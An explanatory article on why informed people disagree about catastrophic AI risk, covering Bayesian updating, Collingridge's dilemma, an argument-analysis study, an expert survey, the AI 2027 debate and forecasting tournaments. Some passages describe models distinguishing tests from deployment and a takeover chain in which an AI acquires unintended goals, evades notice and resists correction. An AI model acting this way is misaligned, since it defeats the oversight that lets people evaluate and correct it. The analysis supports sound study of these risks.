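# Disagreement about catastrophic technologies when forecasts conflict and evidence is scarce

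## What makes a dispute about a dangerous technology hard to settle?

A catastrophic technology is one that some informed people think could cause mass death or an irreversible collapse. Nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens are familiar examples, and some researchers include artificial intelligence (AI). People on opposite sides of a dispute about such a technology often agree on the facts and fear the same outcome, but want different policies because they disagree about what is likely to happen.

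Predictions about the same technology can differ widely. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict and how well, brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger of AI. The institute had found large disagreements between specialists and generalists in a tournament the summer before, and it wanted to learn what drove them. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (2024) reports that the concerned participants, all of them specialists, saw a 20% chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The sceptics put the chance at 0.12%. Most of them were superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts.

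One figure is more than 160 times the other. Both are estimates of the probability of a future event, so nobody can yet check which is more accurate, and if the worst happens, there may be nobody left to check. For now, each group can only revise its forecast as evidence comes in.

### How shared evidence can widen a gap

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, determines how much a piece of evidence E should change a person's confidence in a claim H, such as the claim that a certain technology will cause a catastrophe. The person's prior is the probability they give H before seeing E, and their posterior is the probability they give it afterwards.

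$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E \mid H)\,P(H) + P(E \mid \text{not-}H)\,P(\text{not-}H)}$$

Suppose there are two people much like those in the exercise. One starts with a 20% estimate of the chance that a technology is heading for catastrophe, and the other starts with 0.1%. A laboratory then publishes a worrying test result, which both accept as genuine. They agree that the result had a 50% chance of occurring if the technology is heading for catastrophe and a 5% chance if it is not. The likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false, is 50 divided by 5, or 10.

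For the worried person, the numerator is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and the other term in the denominator is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, so the posterior is 0.10 / 0.14, or about 71%. For the sceptic, the same two terms are 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0005 and 0.05 × 0.999 ≈ 0.05, so the posterior is about 1%. Both people raised their estimates and neither made a mistake, yet the gap between them grew from about 20 percentage points to about 70.

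The reason is easier to see in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. In that form Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The worried person's odds rise from 1:4 to 10:4, and the sceptic's from 1:999 to 10:999. The first person's odds were about 250 times the second's before the test and still are after it, because evidence that both people read in the same way cannot change that ratio. This is hard to see in percentages, where a tenfold change in odds is a large step in the middle of the scale and a tiny one near zero. Someone who compared only the percentages would conclude that the test had polarised the pair, even though the sceptic had become almost ten times as worried. The sceptic would need two more results of the same strength, each independent of the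 others, to reach even odds.

Reassuring news, by contrast, makes the disagreement look smaller. Suppose the test gives a result that is ten times less likely if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. The worried person drops from 20% to about 2.4% and the sceptic from 0.1% to about 0.01%, so the gap shrinks from about 20 percentage points to a little over 2, but their odds still differ by the same factor of 250.

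All this assumes that the two agree about the likelihood ratio, but in a real dispute they may well not. The sceptic may answer that a harmless technology would have produced the same result just as often. For the sceptic, the ratio is then 1 and the evidence changes nothing. People can use Bayes' rule to work out what follows from a prior and a likelihood ratio, but they have to get both from somewhere else.

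When forecasts move further apart, disagreement over what to do does not necessarily grow. People usually choose between uncertain options by expected value, which is the sum of the values of an option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and would certainly prevent a catastrophe that would destroy 200. By this measure, it is worth buying whenever the probability of catastrophe exceeds 1 in 200, or 0.5%. This is the decision threshold, the probability of harm at which the better choice changes. Before the test, the worried person's estimate was above the threshold and the sceptic's was below it, so they disagreed about buying the precaution. After the test, their estimates are 71% and 1%, which are further apart but both above the threshold, so they now agree on buying it. If the precaution had cost 10 units, the threshold would have been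 5% and they would still disagree. It is harder to say whether expected value is the right guide when people dispute the probabilities themselves.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

The 20% and the 0.1% are assumptions in this arithmetic. An insurer can base the price of fire cover on a long record of how many houses burned, but no comparable record exists for advanced AI.

The standard terms for this difference come from the economist Frank Knight. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. He was studying profit rather than catastrophe. Classical theory taught that perfect competition should remove the opportunity for profit, yet profit persists, and Knight examined the role that unmeasurable probabilities play in an economy where it does. He also noted that people use "risk"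 loosely for any kind of uncertainty. They still do, and most of what they now call "AI risk" or "existential risk" would be uncertainty in his terms.

A forecaster can try to estimate the probability of a catastrophe by choosing a reference class, a set of past cases from which to take a base rate. The estimate depends mostly on that choice. Counting the technologies that people once feared would end the world gives a rate of zero so far, while counting species that met a more capable competitor gives a much higher one. Neither set is obviously wrong, and past data cannot show which of them AI belongs to.

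The numbers can still be useful. On one long-standing view, a probability is a degree of belief, meaning how strongly a person expects something and at what odds they would bet on it. Such a number can be compared with other people's, and Bayes' rule applies to it as well as to any other probability. But Knight's distinction rules out treating it as a measurement. The second decimal place in 0.12% comes from pooling judgements, and pooling more of them would not make it a frequency.

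Deep uncertainty is broader than uncertainty in Knight's sense, which one person alone can face. It exists when the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of outcomes. It therefore also covers a group whose members each have a definite estimate but cannot agree on which one to use, as was the case in 2023.

Forecasts of AI progress show how a disagreement about models differs from one about a single quantity. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis that drew on over 100 experts and on nominees from more than 30 countries, describes several paths to 2030 as plausible. Progress might slow or level off because data or energy runs short, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically because AI systems begin to speed up AI research. All of these paths are compatible with the same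 record of past progress. People who expect different paths disagree about which mechanism will dominate, and measuring last year's progress more precisely would not by itself settle that disagreement.

### Acting before the effects are known

Waiting for evidence about a technology may not produce any, and it can make the technology harder to control. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University in England, explained the second problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes his formulation. Early in a technology's life, people could still control it, but they know too little about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow".

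Collingridge explained the second half of the dilemma by what he called entrenchment. Once a technology has spread, other technologies come to depend on it, and changing it means changing them too. He found that long lead times, large units, high capital costs and reliance on specialised infrastructure make mistakes slow and expensive to undo. His cases included nuclear power, high-rise housing, irrigation schemes in developing countries and the American space shuttle.

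In *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, Liebert and Schmidt (2010) question three assumptions behind the dilemma. The first is that technology develops from an early phase to a late one, though Collingridge is vague about where either begins. The second is that knowledge means knowledge of future consequences. The third is that politicians steer technology from outside. They argue that much modern research pursues a practical purpose from the start, so people can examine its potential and the intentions behind it long before any consequences appear, and researchers can shape the work from within.

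The point about purposes applies well to a bomb, whose builders intend the destruction and can estimate it in advance. It applies less well when nobody intends the feared harm, as in many of the scenarios that worry AI researchers. In those cases, examining the developers' aims would reveal little wrong.

Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless. He advised societies to prefer technologies whose errors can be found and corrected quickly and make little difference to the final result. This advice is practical for housing or power stations, but it is limited for a catastrophic technology because the worst error leaves no chance of a remedy. People can still learn from smaller accidents, provided that these resemble the catastrophic one.

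Bengio and colleagues describe a related problem in AI policy, which they call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may adopt ineffective or harmful measures that can become entrenched, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described the problem in similar terms a year earlier.

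The two dilemmas are similar, but Collingridge worried about technologies becoming entrenched, while in the evidence dilemma a bad rule can become entrenched too. Early action therefore has a drawback even for someone who thinks the danger is real. Delay makes the technology harder to control in Collingridge's dilemma, whereas in the evidence dilemma the harm may occur before regulators act.

In 2025, several AI companies ran tests before release that could not rule out that their new models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. The companies had no proof of danger either, and Bengio and colleagues note that it remains difficult to tell how much material obstacles still hold back a would-be attacker. The companies released the models with additional safeguards, treating the possibility of harm as reason enough to take precautions but not to withhold the models.

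Disputes about a dangerous technology are hard to settle partly because tests can be unreliable. Bengio and colleagues report that a model's performance before release does not reliably predict its behaviour in use, and that it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real deployment. In Bayesian terms, this pushes the likelihood ratio of a clean result towards 1. If a dangerous model would pass about as often as a safe one, a pass is only weak evidence of safety. Access to information is also unequal. Developers know what safety problems arose in training and how internal evaluations went, but outsiders often do not, so the parties may not be updating on the same evidence. Bengio and colleagues trace the dilemma to these gaps in science and access. Slow institutions and competition between firms make it worse, because they can prevent a response even after the evidence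 is in.

Some early actions produce evidence, which makes the choice between acting and waiting less stark. Bengio and colleagues list incident reporting, safety evaluations and whistleblower protection among the measures that governments have begun to introduce. These measures shorten the wait for some kinds of evidence but help much less with a harm that gives no warning.

### What will happen, how to find out, and what to do meanwhile

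Arguments about dangerous technologies often mix up the questions of what will happen, what evidence should change people's minds, and what society should do. People who put the risk of catastrophe at 20% and 0.12% disagree about what will happen, but they might agree about which discoveries over the next five years should change their minds. Two people who both say 5% might disagree about that evidence, with one trusting laboratory tests and the other believing that only wide use will reveal the danger. They might also disagree about whether 5% justifies a halt. Bengio and colleagues address only the first two questions and make no policy recommendations. That restraint is reasonable, because even an agreed forecast of 5% would leave open how much a society should give up to reduce the risk to 4%.

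The questions are distinct, but their answers affect one another. Who does the research affects what everyone predicts. Genus and Stirling recount Collingridge's example of Kehoe, the leading scientific authority on environmental lead in the 1930s. His findings came to determine the safe exposure limit, which was wrong. Anyone predicting lead's effects on people at the time was relying on a field that Kehoe dominated.

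People's actions also affect whether a forecast comes true. Collingridge described a "hedging circle" in energy planning. Planners assumed high growth in demand, just in case, and built enough supply to meet it. Consumers adjusted to the plentiful supply, and demand grew as the planners had assumed. A forecast of catastrophe can instead prevent what it predicts, by alarming people into effective precautions, and then look like a false alarm. An estimate such as a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100 is therefore incomplete unless the forecaster states which precautions it assumes. Two forecasters may give different numbers only because they assume different precautions, and would agree if they assumed the same ones.

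## Do the two sides disagree about facts, forecasts or values?

People who disagree about a dangerous technology may believe different things about the present, expect different futures, or want different things. Better data can correct a mistake about the present and research can narrow a dispute about causes, but people who want different things will probably have to bargain. The best evidence on the sources of disagreement comes from the dispute about AI, where researchers have analysed the arguments and asked experts for their reasons.

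### Where opposing arguments part ways

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analysed nearly all of the first 493 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, released between April 2018 and March 2026. The podcast consists of long interviews, and its guests include many AI researchers and technology entrepreneurs. They separated each guest's arguments about AI into conclusions and the premises behind them.

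They distinguished five types of premise: factual premises, about what is or was the case; forecasts, about what will happen; causal premises, about what leads to what; definitional premises, about what a word covers; and evaluative premises, about what is good or bad.

Language models did the sorting. DeepSeek and Claude separately extracted the reasoning from summaries of what each guest had said, and GPT-4.1 compared their answers with the source and made the final decision. The models also filled in unstated premises that the arguments needed. This was important for finding values, because speakers left 42.5% of their evaluative premises unstated, compared with about 9% of their factual ones.

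The corpus yielded 1,943 conclusions, and a typical chain of reasoning had five premises. On existential risk, 87 conclusions were optimistic and 106 pessimistic. The researchers paired each optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, and the models classified 7,526 of the resulting 9,182 pairs as contradictory. The models then identified the premises that clashed. They labelled a clash a "root" if it did not depend on another clash, and a "derivative" if settling another clash would remove it.

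Yann LeCun, an AI scientist, thinks the catastrophic risks of AI are overstated, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. LeCun expects such systems to arrive gradually. He argues that engineers will first build something as smart as a cat and add guardrails as they work up from there. Yampolskiy expects systems that keep improving and eventually modify themselves, and he compares permanent safety to a perpetual motion machine.

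Both men treat human extinction as unacceptable. The models identified seven disagreements between them, four of which would disappear if they agreed on how gradually AI capability will increase. They also disagree about whether well-behaved AI systems could contain rogue ones. Countermeasures have followed earlier technologies, but the two men disagree about whether they would come in time to prevent a disaster that allows no second attempt.

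To see whether this pattern was typical, the researchers compared the clashes with a random baseline, in which each type of premise causes clashes in proportion to how often guests used it. The table gives each type's share of the root clashes, with the baseline in brackets. The evaluative figure for companionship covers all clashes, including derivative ones.

| Type of premise | Existential risk | Jobs | AI companionship |
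|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
| Forecast | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
| Factual | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
| Evaluative | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) | 33.4% (25.6%) |

About two-thirds of disagreements about existential risk stem from causal claims or forecasts. Differences over facts cause half as many disagreements as the baseline predicts, and differences over values cause about one in nine.

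The debate about jobs depends even more on forecasts. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs. They disagree about whether the gains will spread and whether displaced workers will recover without new policies. They also differ over values, because Dalio thinks a change that is good on average can still be an emergency for the people it harms.

Values and definitions have a larger role in the debate about AI companions. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a companion-chatbot company, argues that conversational AI can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doesn't contest her measurements, but he prefers human interaction and doubts that an artificial partner supplies the same good. The models found a contradiction in only about a quarter of the pairs of optimists and pessimists. The debate has only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions,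 and the excess of value clashes could be due to chance.

The baseline makes disagreement about facts look rarer than it is. Speakers often cite facts because nobody disputes them. Yampolskiy's premise that perpetual motion is impossible counts towards the 38.6%, although no guest was likely to challenge it. Facts would probably fall below such a baseline in most arguments. The raw shares are better evidence, and causes and forecasts are still well ahead of facts there.

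The machine coding adds some uncertainty. On existential risk, the two models placed a clash at exactly the same point in only 59.9% of cases, although when they found the same clash, they classified it the same way 84.6% of the time. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted chains without reservation, but they checked only the extraction, not the later classification of clashes. The categories also overlap. The models coded the dispute over countermeasures as factual, yet LeCun and Yampolskiy might agree on every past case and still disagree about whether the next one will be similar.

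The thousands of pairs also come from fewer than 200 conclusions, stated by guests one host invited. Koçak and colleagues widened their margins of error because each conclusion appears in many pairs, but no statistical correction can make the guests representative. The study covers the reasons people give in public, which may differ from the reasons that persuaded them.

### What AI experts believe about the machines

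A survey avoids some of these problems because respondents all answer the same questions in private. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. About 10% answered, giving a sample of 111. Two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9%, or about ten people, were AI safety researchers.

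Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and their answers tended to form two clusters. People in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future AI will have no goals of its own, that people can always turn it off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People in the other saw it as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. These are mostly forecasts and causal claims about how machines will behave, so the results are consistent with those of the podcast study, which used a different method.

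Some 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both, so the clusters were not two opposed camps. The two answers are consistent if these respondents thought the danger was smaller than the people most vocal about it claim, but still worth some work.

Respondents who were more familiar with safety research tended to be more concerned. Only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. It means the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Respondents who knew the term better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23) and accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers.

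Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than from disagreement with its premises. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, which would also produce a correlation between familiarity and concern. Field also had each respondent read one of four short passages, chosen at random, and their opinions barely changed. This is only weak evidence against the idea that sceptics haven't heard the arguments, because the reading took just a few minutes. People who care about AI safety may also have been more willing to answer the survey.

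### Why informed people expect different futures

Two forecasts from April 2025 show how widely informed people can disagree about AI. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicted that superhuman AI would change the world more over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution did. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compared AI to electricity and expected its effects to spread over decades.

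Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of reference class. If AI belongs with electricity and the internet, the record suggests slow adoption, painful adjustment and no catastrophe. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that this conclusion doesn't follow from gradual effects, because AI's effects may be gradual at first and still depart from the earlier pattern later.

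AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by the team behind *AI 2027*, uses the start of the COVID-19 pandemic to illustrate the problem. In March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two groups of commentators. "Growthers" extrapolated from the virus's rapid spread in Wuhan, while "base-raters" noted that very bad scenarios rarely come true. The growthers were right that time. The reply admits that other alarms came to nothing and suggests the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet as an example. A single success is weak evidence of how often growthers are right, and estimating that would require deciding which past alarms resemble the alarm about AI.

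The two sides also disagree about the pace of change. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* reports that sceptics in a forecasting tournament tended to expect gradual change and a resilient world, while concerned experts expected more abrupt shifts. Both groups put the chance of "powerful AI" by 2100 at about 90%, so they differed mainly over what would follow. Pace affects the risk because people fix problems with most technologies by trial and error, which requires time between a warning and a disaster. Continuous progress can still be too fast for that. AI Futures Project, for example, expects growth to become very steep without a sudden jump.

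Experts' views of a danger may partly reflect who chooses to study it. In Field's survey, safety researchers' average agreement with the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57 out of 5, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for industry staff. Studying the danger may convince people that it is real, but people who already think so are also more likely to choose the job. People who think AI is too dangerous to build seldom apply to build it, so the industry average may also reflect who chooses to work there. Narayanan questions who counts as an expert. In slides for a World Bank conference, he argues that people in a profession know more than computer scientists and economists about what AI can and cannot do in their work. A radiologist may therefore be better at forecasting AI's effect on radiology, but has no special knowledge of whether a future system would resist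 being switched off.

### Multiplying the steps of a long argument

Many arguments for expecting catastrophe rely on theory about systems that don't exist yet, and people differ in how far they trust such reasoning. Field borrows a distinction from the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt between an engineering approach and a philosophical one. The engineering approach starts from the faults of existing systems, while the philosophical approach considers very advanced systems and accepts thought experiments that seem implausible given today's systems. Someone who takes the engineering approach will usually doubt each step of a long argument a little more, and together these small doubts make the conclusion seem much less likely.

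Suppose that an argument for catastrophe has six steps. People build AI that outperforms them at most work, they give it wide autonomy, it acquires goals that they did not intend, they fail to notice in time, it gains enough power to resist correction, and the loss of control proves permanent. The probability of the whole chain is the product

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times p_4 \times p_5 \times p_6$$

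where each term is the probability of that step if all the earlier ones have happened. A person who gives every step 0.8 gets 0.8⁶, or about 26%, and a person who gives every step 0.4 gets 0.4⁶, or about 0.4%. They differ by a factor of two at each step and by a factor of 64 at the end.

The same arithmetic could produce a gap like the one among the forecasters in 2023. With six equally probable steps, a forecast of 20% requires a probability of about 76% at each step, and a forecast of 0.12% requires about 33%. Neither figure sounds extreme for an uncertain claim about the future. Two people could find each other fairly reasonable on any single step and still reach final probabilities that differ by a factor of almost 170.

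Concerned people reply that several routes may lead to the same harm. Koçak and colleagues listed 32 causal mechanisms behind the pessimistic conclusions on existential risk. If there were three independent routes, each as likely as the chain above, the worried person's total would rise from 26% to 60% and the sceptic's from 0.4% to 1.2%. But the routes are unlikely to be independent. If AI turned out to be easy to control, most of the routes that involve losing control would be ruled out at once.

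A more serious objection is that the steps aren't independent either. Suppose the sceptic thinks there is an even chance that AI is hard to control, in which case each step has a probability of 0.7, and otherwise each has a probability of 0.1. Asked about any one step, the sceptic would say 0.4, the average of the two. But the probability of all six is half of 0.7⁶ plus half of 0.1⁶, or about 5.9%, which is 14 times the result of multiplying six 0.4s together. The correct calculation multiplies the probability of each step given the earlier ones, rather than the probability of each step on its own. If the AI has already acquired unintended goals and escaped notice, it is probably hard to control, so the remaining steps become more likely.

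The result also depends on how the argument is divided into steps. Twelve steps at 0.8 each give 7%, whereas six gave 26%, so a sceptic can lower the total by splitting steps that a believer would treat as one. Multiplication can also support the pessimists. If safety requires that nothing goes badly wrong for a hundred years, and each year has a 99% chance of passing safely, the chance of getting through them all is about 37%. Yampolskiy argues this way when he compares permanent safety to keeping very complex software free of bugs for a century or more.

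Each detail added to a scenario makes the whole scenario less likely. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that he and his co-authors wanted their scenario to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. They thought specific hypotheses were useful even if any particular one was unlikely. A reader who shows that one event in the scenario is improbable has therefore shown little about the broader forecast.

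### AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology, premise by premise

The scenario in *AI 2027* depends mainly on AI speeding up AI research. According to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), lead author Daniel Kokotajlo outlined four milestones, from a superhuman coder in early 2027 to artificial superintelligence. In their reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the team say this self-improvement is their key point of disagreement and expect it within 2 to 10 years.

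The two sides also disagree about which premise divides them. Narayanan and Kapoor don't regard AI's ability to improve its own design as the main issue. In a guide to their essay "AI as Normal Technology", published in the newsletter of the same name, they argue that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the system, in the need for products, real-world experience, and changes to organisations and laws, so an AI that improved its own design would still face them.

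They also disagree about how fast AI can learn. *AI as Normal Technology* points to self-driving cars, which took over two decades to develop because safety limited how quickly engineers could expand testing on real roads. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. It attributes the delay to the amount of data today's systems need, and says future systems may need less.

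The two sides mostly disagree about which facts about adoption predict the future, and neither needs to deny the other's facts. Narayanan and Kapoor surveyed about 50 uses of software that predicts individuals' behaviour, in areas such as criminal justice and insurance, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They also cite a study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and argues that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace. In its scenario, the users who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces, and a hospital's caution would do little to slow them.

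They also disagree about how far AI can surpass people. Narayanan and Kapoor think that trained people are already close to the limit in forecasting political events and in persuading others to act against their own interests, because chance plays a large part. The *AI 2027* team accept that there is a limit but see no reason for it to be at the human level. This disagreement affects how each side thinks about safety. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on auditing, monitoring and ordinary security to control even AI systems with imperfect goals. The *AI 2027* team think these measures suit early systems but would fail against much more capable ones, just as ordinary computer security fails against a determined intelligence service.

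Narayanan and Kapoor say that positions between the two sides are hard to find, because each side holds a connected set of causal beliefs and mixing them risks inconsistency. This is only partly true of their own view, since they treat their economic and safety arguments as largely separate. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they note that many readers accept the economic argument but not the safety argument.

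In July 2025, members of the AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology teams spent two days at a workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future, but found none. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) listed 11 points of agreement in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay published that November. The central one concerns "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which they define as AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can do, but faster and more cheaply. Both teams agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until strong AGI existed, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived within a decade.

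Both teams thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. Three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030 (Kokotajlo), 2033 (Thomas Larsen) and 2035 (Lifland), each two to four years later than their medians when the scenario came out. Both teams also thought it possible that AI systems would match or beat experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, but none of them would be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. So events may fit both forecasts equally well for several years.

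Their policy proposals overlapped too. They agreed that nobody has solved the problem of making AI reliably follow human intentions, that current AI should not control critical systems, and that companies should face audits and disclose their safety measures. They also agreed that rapid AI improvement in secret would be dangerous. Most of these positions make sense under either forecast, so neither side had to change its forecast to agree on them.

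### Do values come first?

On a rival view, people disagree about forecasts because they hold different values. Dan Kahan, a legal scholar at Yale University, studied what he called cultural cognition, people's tendency to accept claims about risk that fit the values of their own group. In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks* (2012), Kahan, Peters and colleagues found that Americans who were better at science and arithmetic were more divided over climate change along cultural lines. If ignorance had caused the disagreement, they should have been less divided.

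The podcast study can't rule out that people argue about causes because they differ in values, as cultural cognition predicts. Someone whose values make them distrust a technology will rarely give that as the reason. They are more likely to say that its controls will fail, which the models would record as a causal premise. Koçak and colleagues say that they study where arguments diverge, while the older theories are about why people came to hold their beliefs.

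The researchers offer two defences of their finding that values are secondary. Their method recovers unstated value premises, and months of direct discussion in the 2023 forecasting exercise also traced the disagreement to differences over causes and forecasts. Both defences answer the objection that the researchers overlooked a value on which someone's argument depended, but a value can influence which evidence a person finds convincing without appearing as a premise.

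Both theories can explain one result in Field's survey. Respondents who wanted AGI soon scored an average of 3.4 on the statement that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, while those who never wanted it scored 1.8. Believing this statement gives people good reason to want AGI sooner, but wanting AGI sooner also gives them a motive to believe it, and a survey taken at one moment cannot separate the two effects. Interests may have a similar effect to values, as guests from industry on the podcast were less likely to be pessimistic.

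The joint essay is better evidence that the two sides don't simply disagree about values, because its authors expected very different futures but agreed on what to fear and on much of what to do. But they were a handful of people who had chosen to cooperate.

A proper test would measure experts' cultural values and check whether greater knowledge of AI drives people with different values further apart, as it did with climate change. Neither Field nor Koçak and colleagues measured those values. Kahan's subjects were also members of the public, and climate change had already divided American politics. Koçak and colleagues warn that the AI dispute could become a similar conflict over identity and values. People would then be less willing to change their minds, even if the evidence about control or jobs became much clearer.

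## Did argument or early results bring opposed forecasters closer?

People who disagree about a distant danger might come to agree by arguing, or by seeing whose short-term predictions come true. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried both. It held a large tournament in 2022 and, in 2023, the smaller exercise that produced the forecasts of 20% and 0.12%. By mid-2025, enough of the tournament's short-term questions had resolved to compare the two sides' accuracy.

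### Prizes for persuasion

Ordinary forecasting tournaments reward people whose predictions come true, but nobody could be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argued that such tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and short-term events that can stand in for the long-term outcome are hard to find.

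The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, who were superforecasters and specialists in fields relevant to existential risk. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of deliberation, in which participants had an incentive to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* says that bonuses went to people who both wrote persuasive explanations and predicted other participants' forecasts well. The institute could measure these skills immediately, and it wanted to learn whether people who have them also make reliable long-range forecasts.

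The table shows the median forecasts for 2100. The AI figures come from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the full report on the 2023 exercise by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. In the two AI rows, "specialists" means AI specialists.

| Outcome by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
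| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

In percentage points, the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. Participants who gave high estimates for AI tended to do the same for pandemics and nuclear weapons, so their forecasts probably reflect a general view of how fragile the world is as well as beliefs about AI.

Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants were updating by Bayes' rule on clues about the distant future. They find it less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when no one can soon prove them wrong. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the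 short term, and overestimated how worried others were about AI in the long run.

The first finding also has an innocent explanation. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only once it far exceeds human ability should make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for the end of the century. The overestimate is harder to explain this way, though people who talk mostly to others who share their concern could easily make that mistake.

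Several participants blamed the format. In comments on the institute's announcement, one said he had waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten his own reasoning by the time it came. He also recalled working with a dozen mostly anonymous users. Another doubted that comment threads were suited to such complex topics. Among the specialists, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The specialists were also an unusual group, since about 42% had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about existential risk is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters.

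The way the institute asked its questions may also have affected the numbers. In a separate survey, members of the public estimated extinction risk to be about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", than in percentages. An institute staff member thought the effect would be weaker among tournament participants, who were more used to probabilities or had already formed a view. If it affected them at all, some of the gap between the groups could come from how comfortable each was with very small numbers.

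### Eight weeks of supervised argument

The 2023 exercise addressed some of these complaints. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree to represent each other's views fairly and say in advance what evidence would change their minds. The researchers recruited 11 sceptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament, and 11 concerned participants whom they expected to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended some of the concerned participants.

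Over eight weeks in April and May, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each person had an hour-long video call with someone from the other side. They summarised each other's views and then looked for questions that might change their minds. Moderators joined about 35 of these calls. The sceptics also read a series of essays on why this century may be decisive, and most questioned AI risk specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. If the sceptics were unconcerned only because they had never heard a good case for concern, these essays and conversations should have changed their forecasts.

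| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |

The two groups' median forecasts moved slightly closer. The odds implied by the concerned group's median were about 330 times those implied by the sceptics' median at the start, and about 210 times at the end. But the sceptics' mean fell while their median rose, so it is doubtful that they moved towards the other side. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them, excluding one who had corrected a typing error.

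In the concerned group, six people lowered their forecasts and nobody raised them. Three of the six gave the policy response to AI as their reason. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and governments and the public were taking the danger more seriously than these participants had expected. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason. Only one of the six cited something like an argument from the debate, which was a better understanding of how many other species had survived the rise of humans. The concerned participants might therefore have moved about as far over those two months without the debate.

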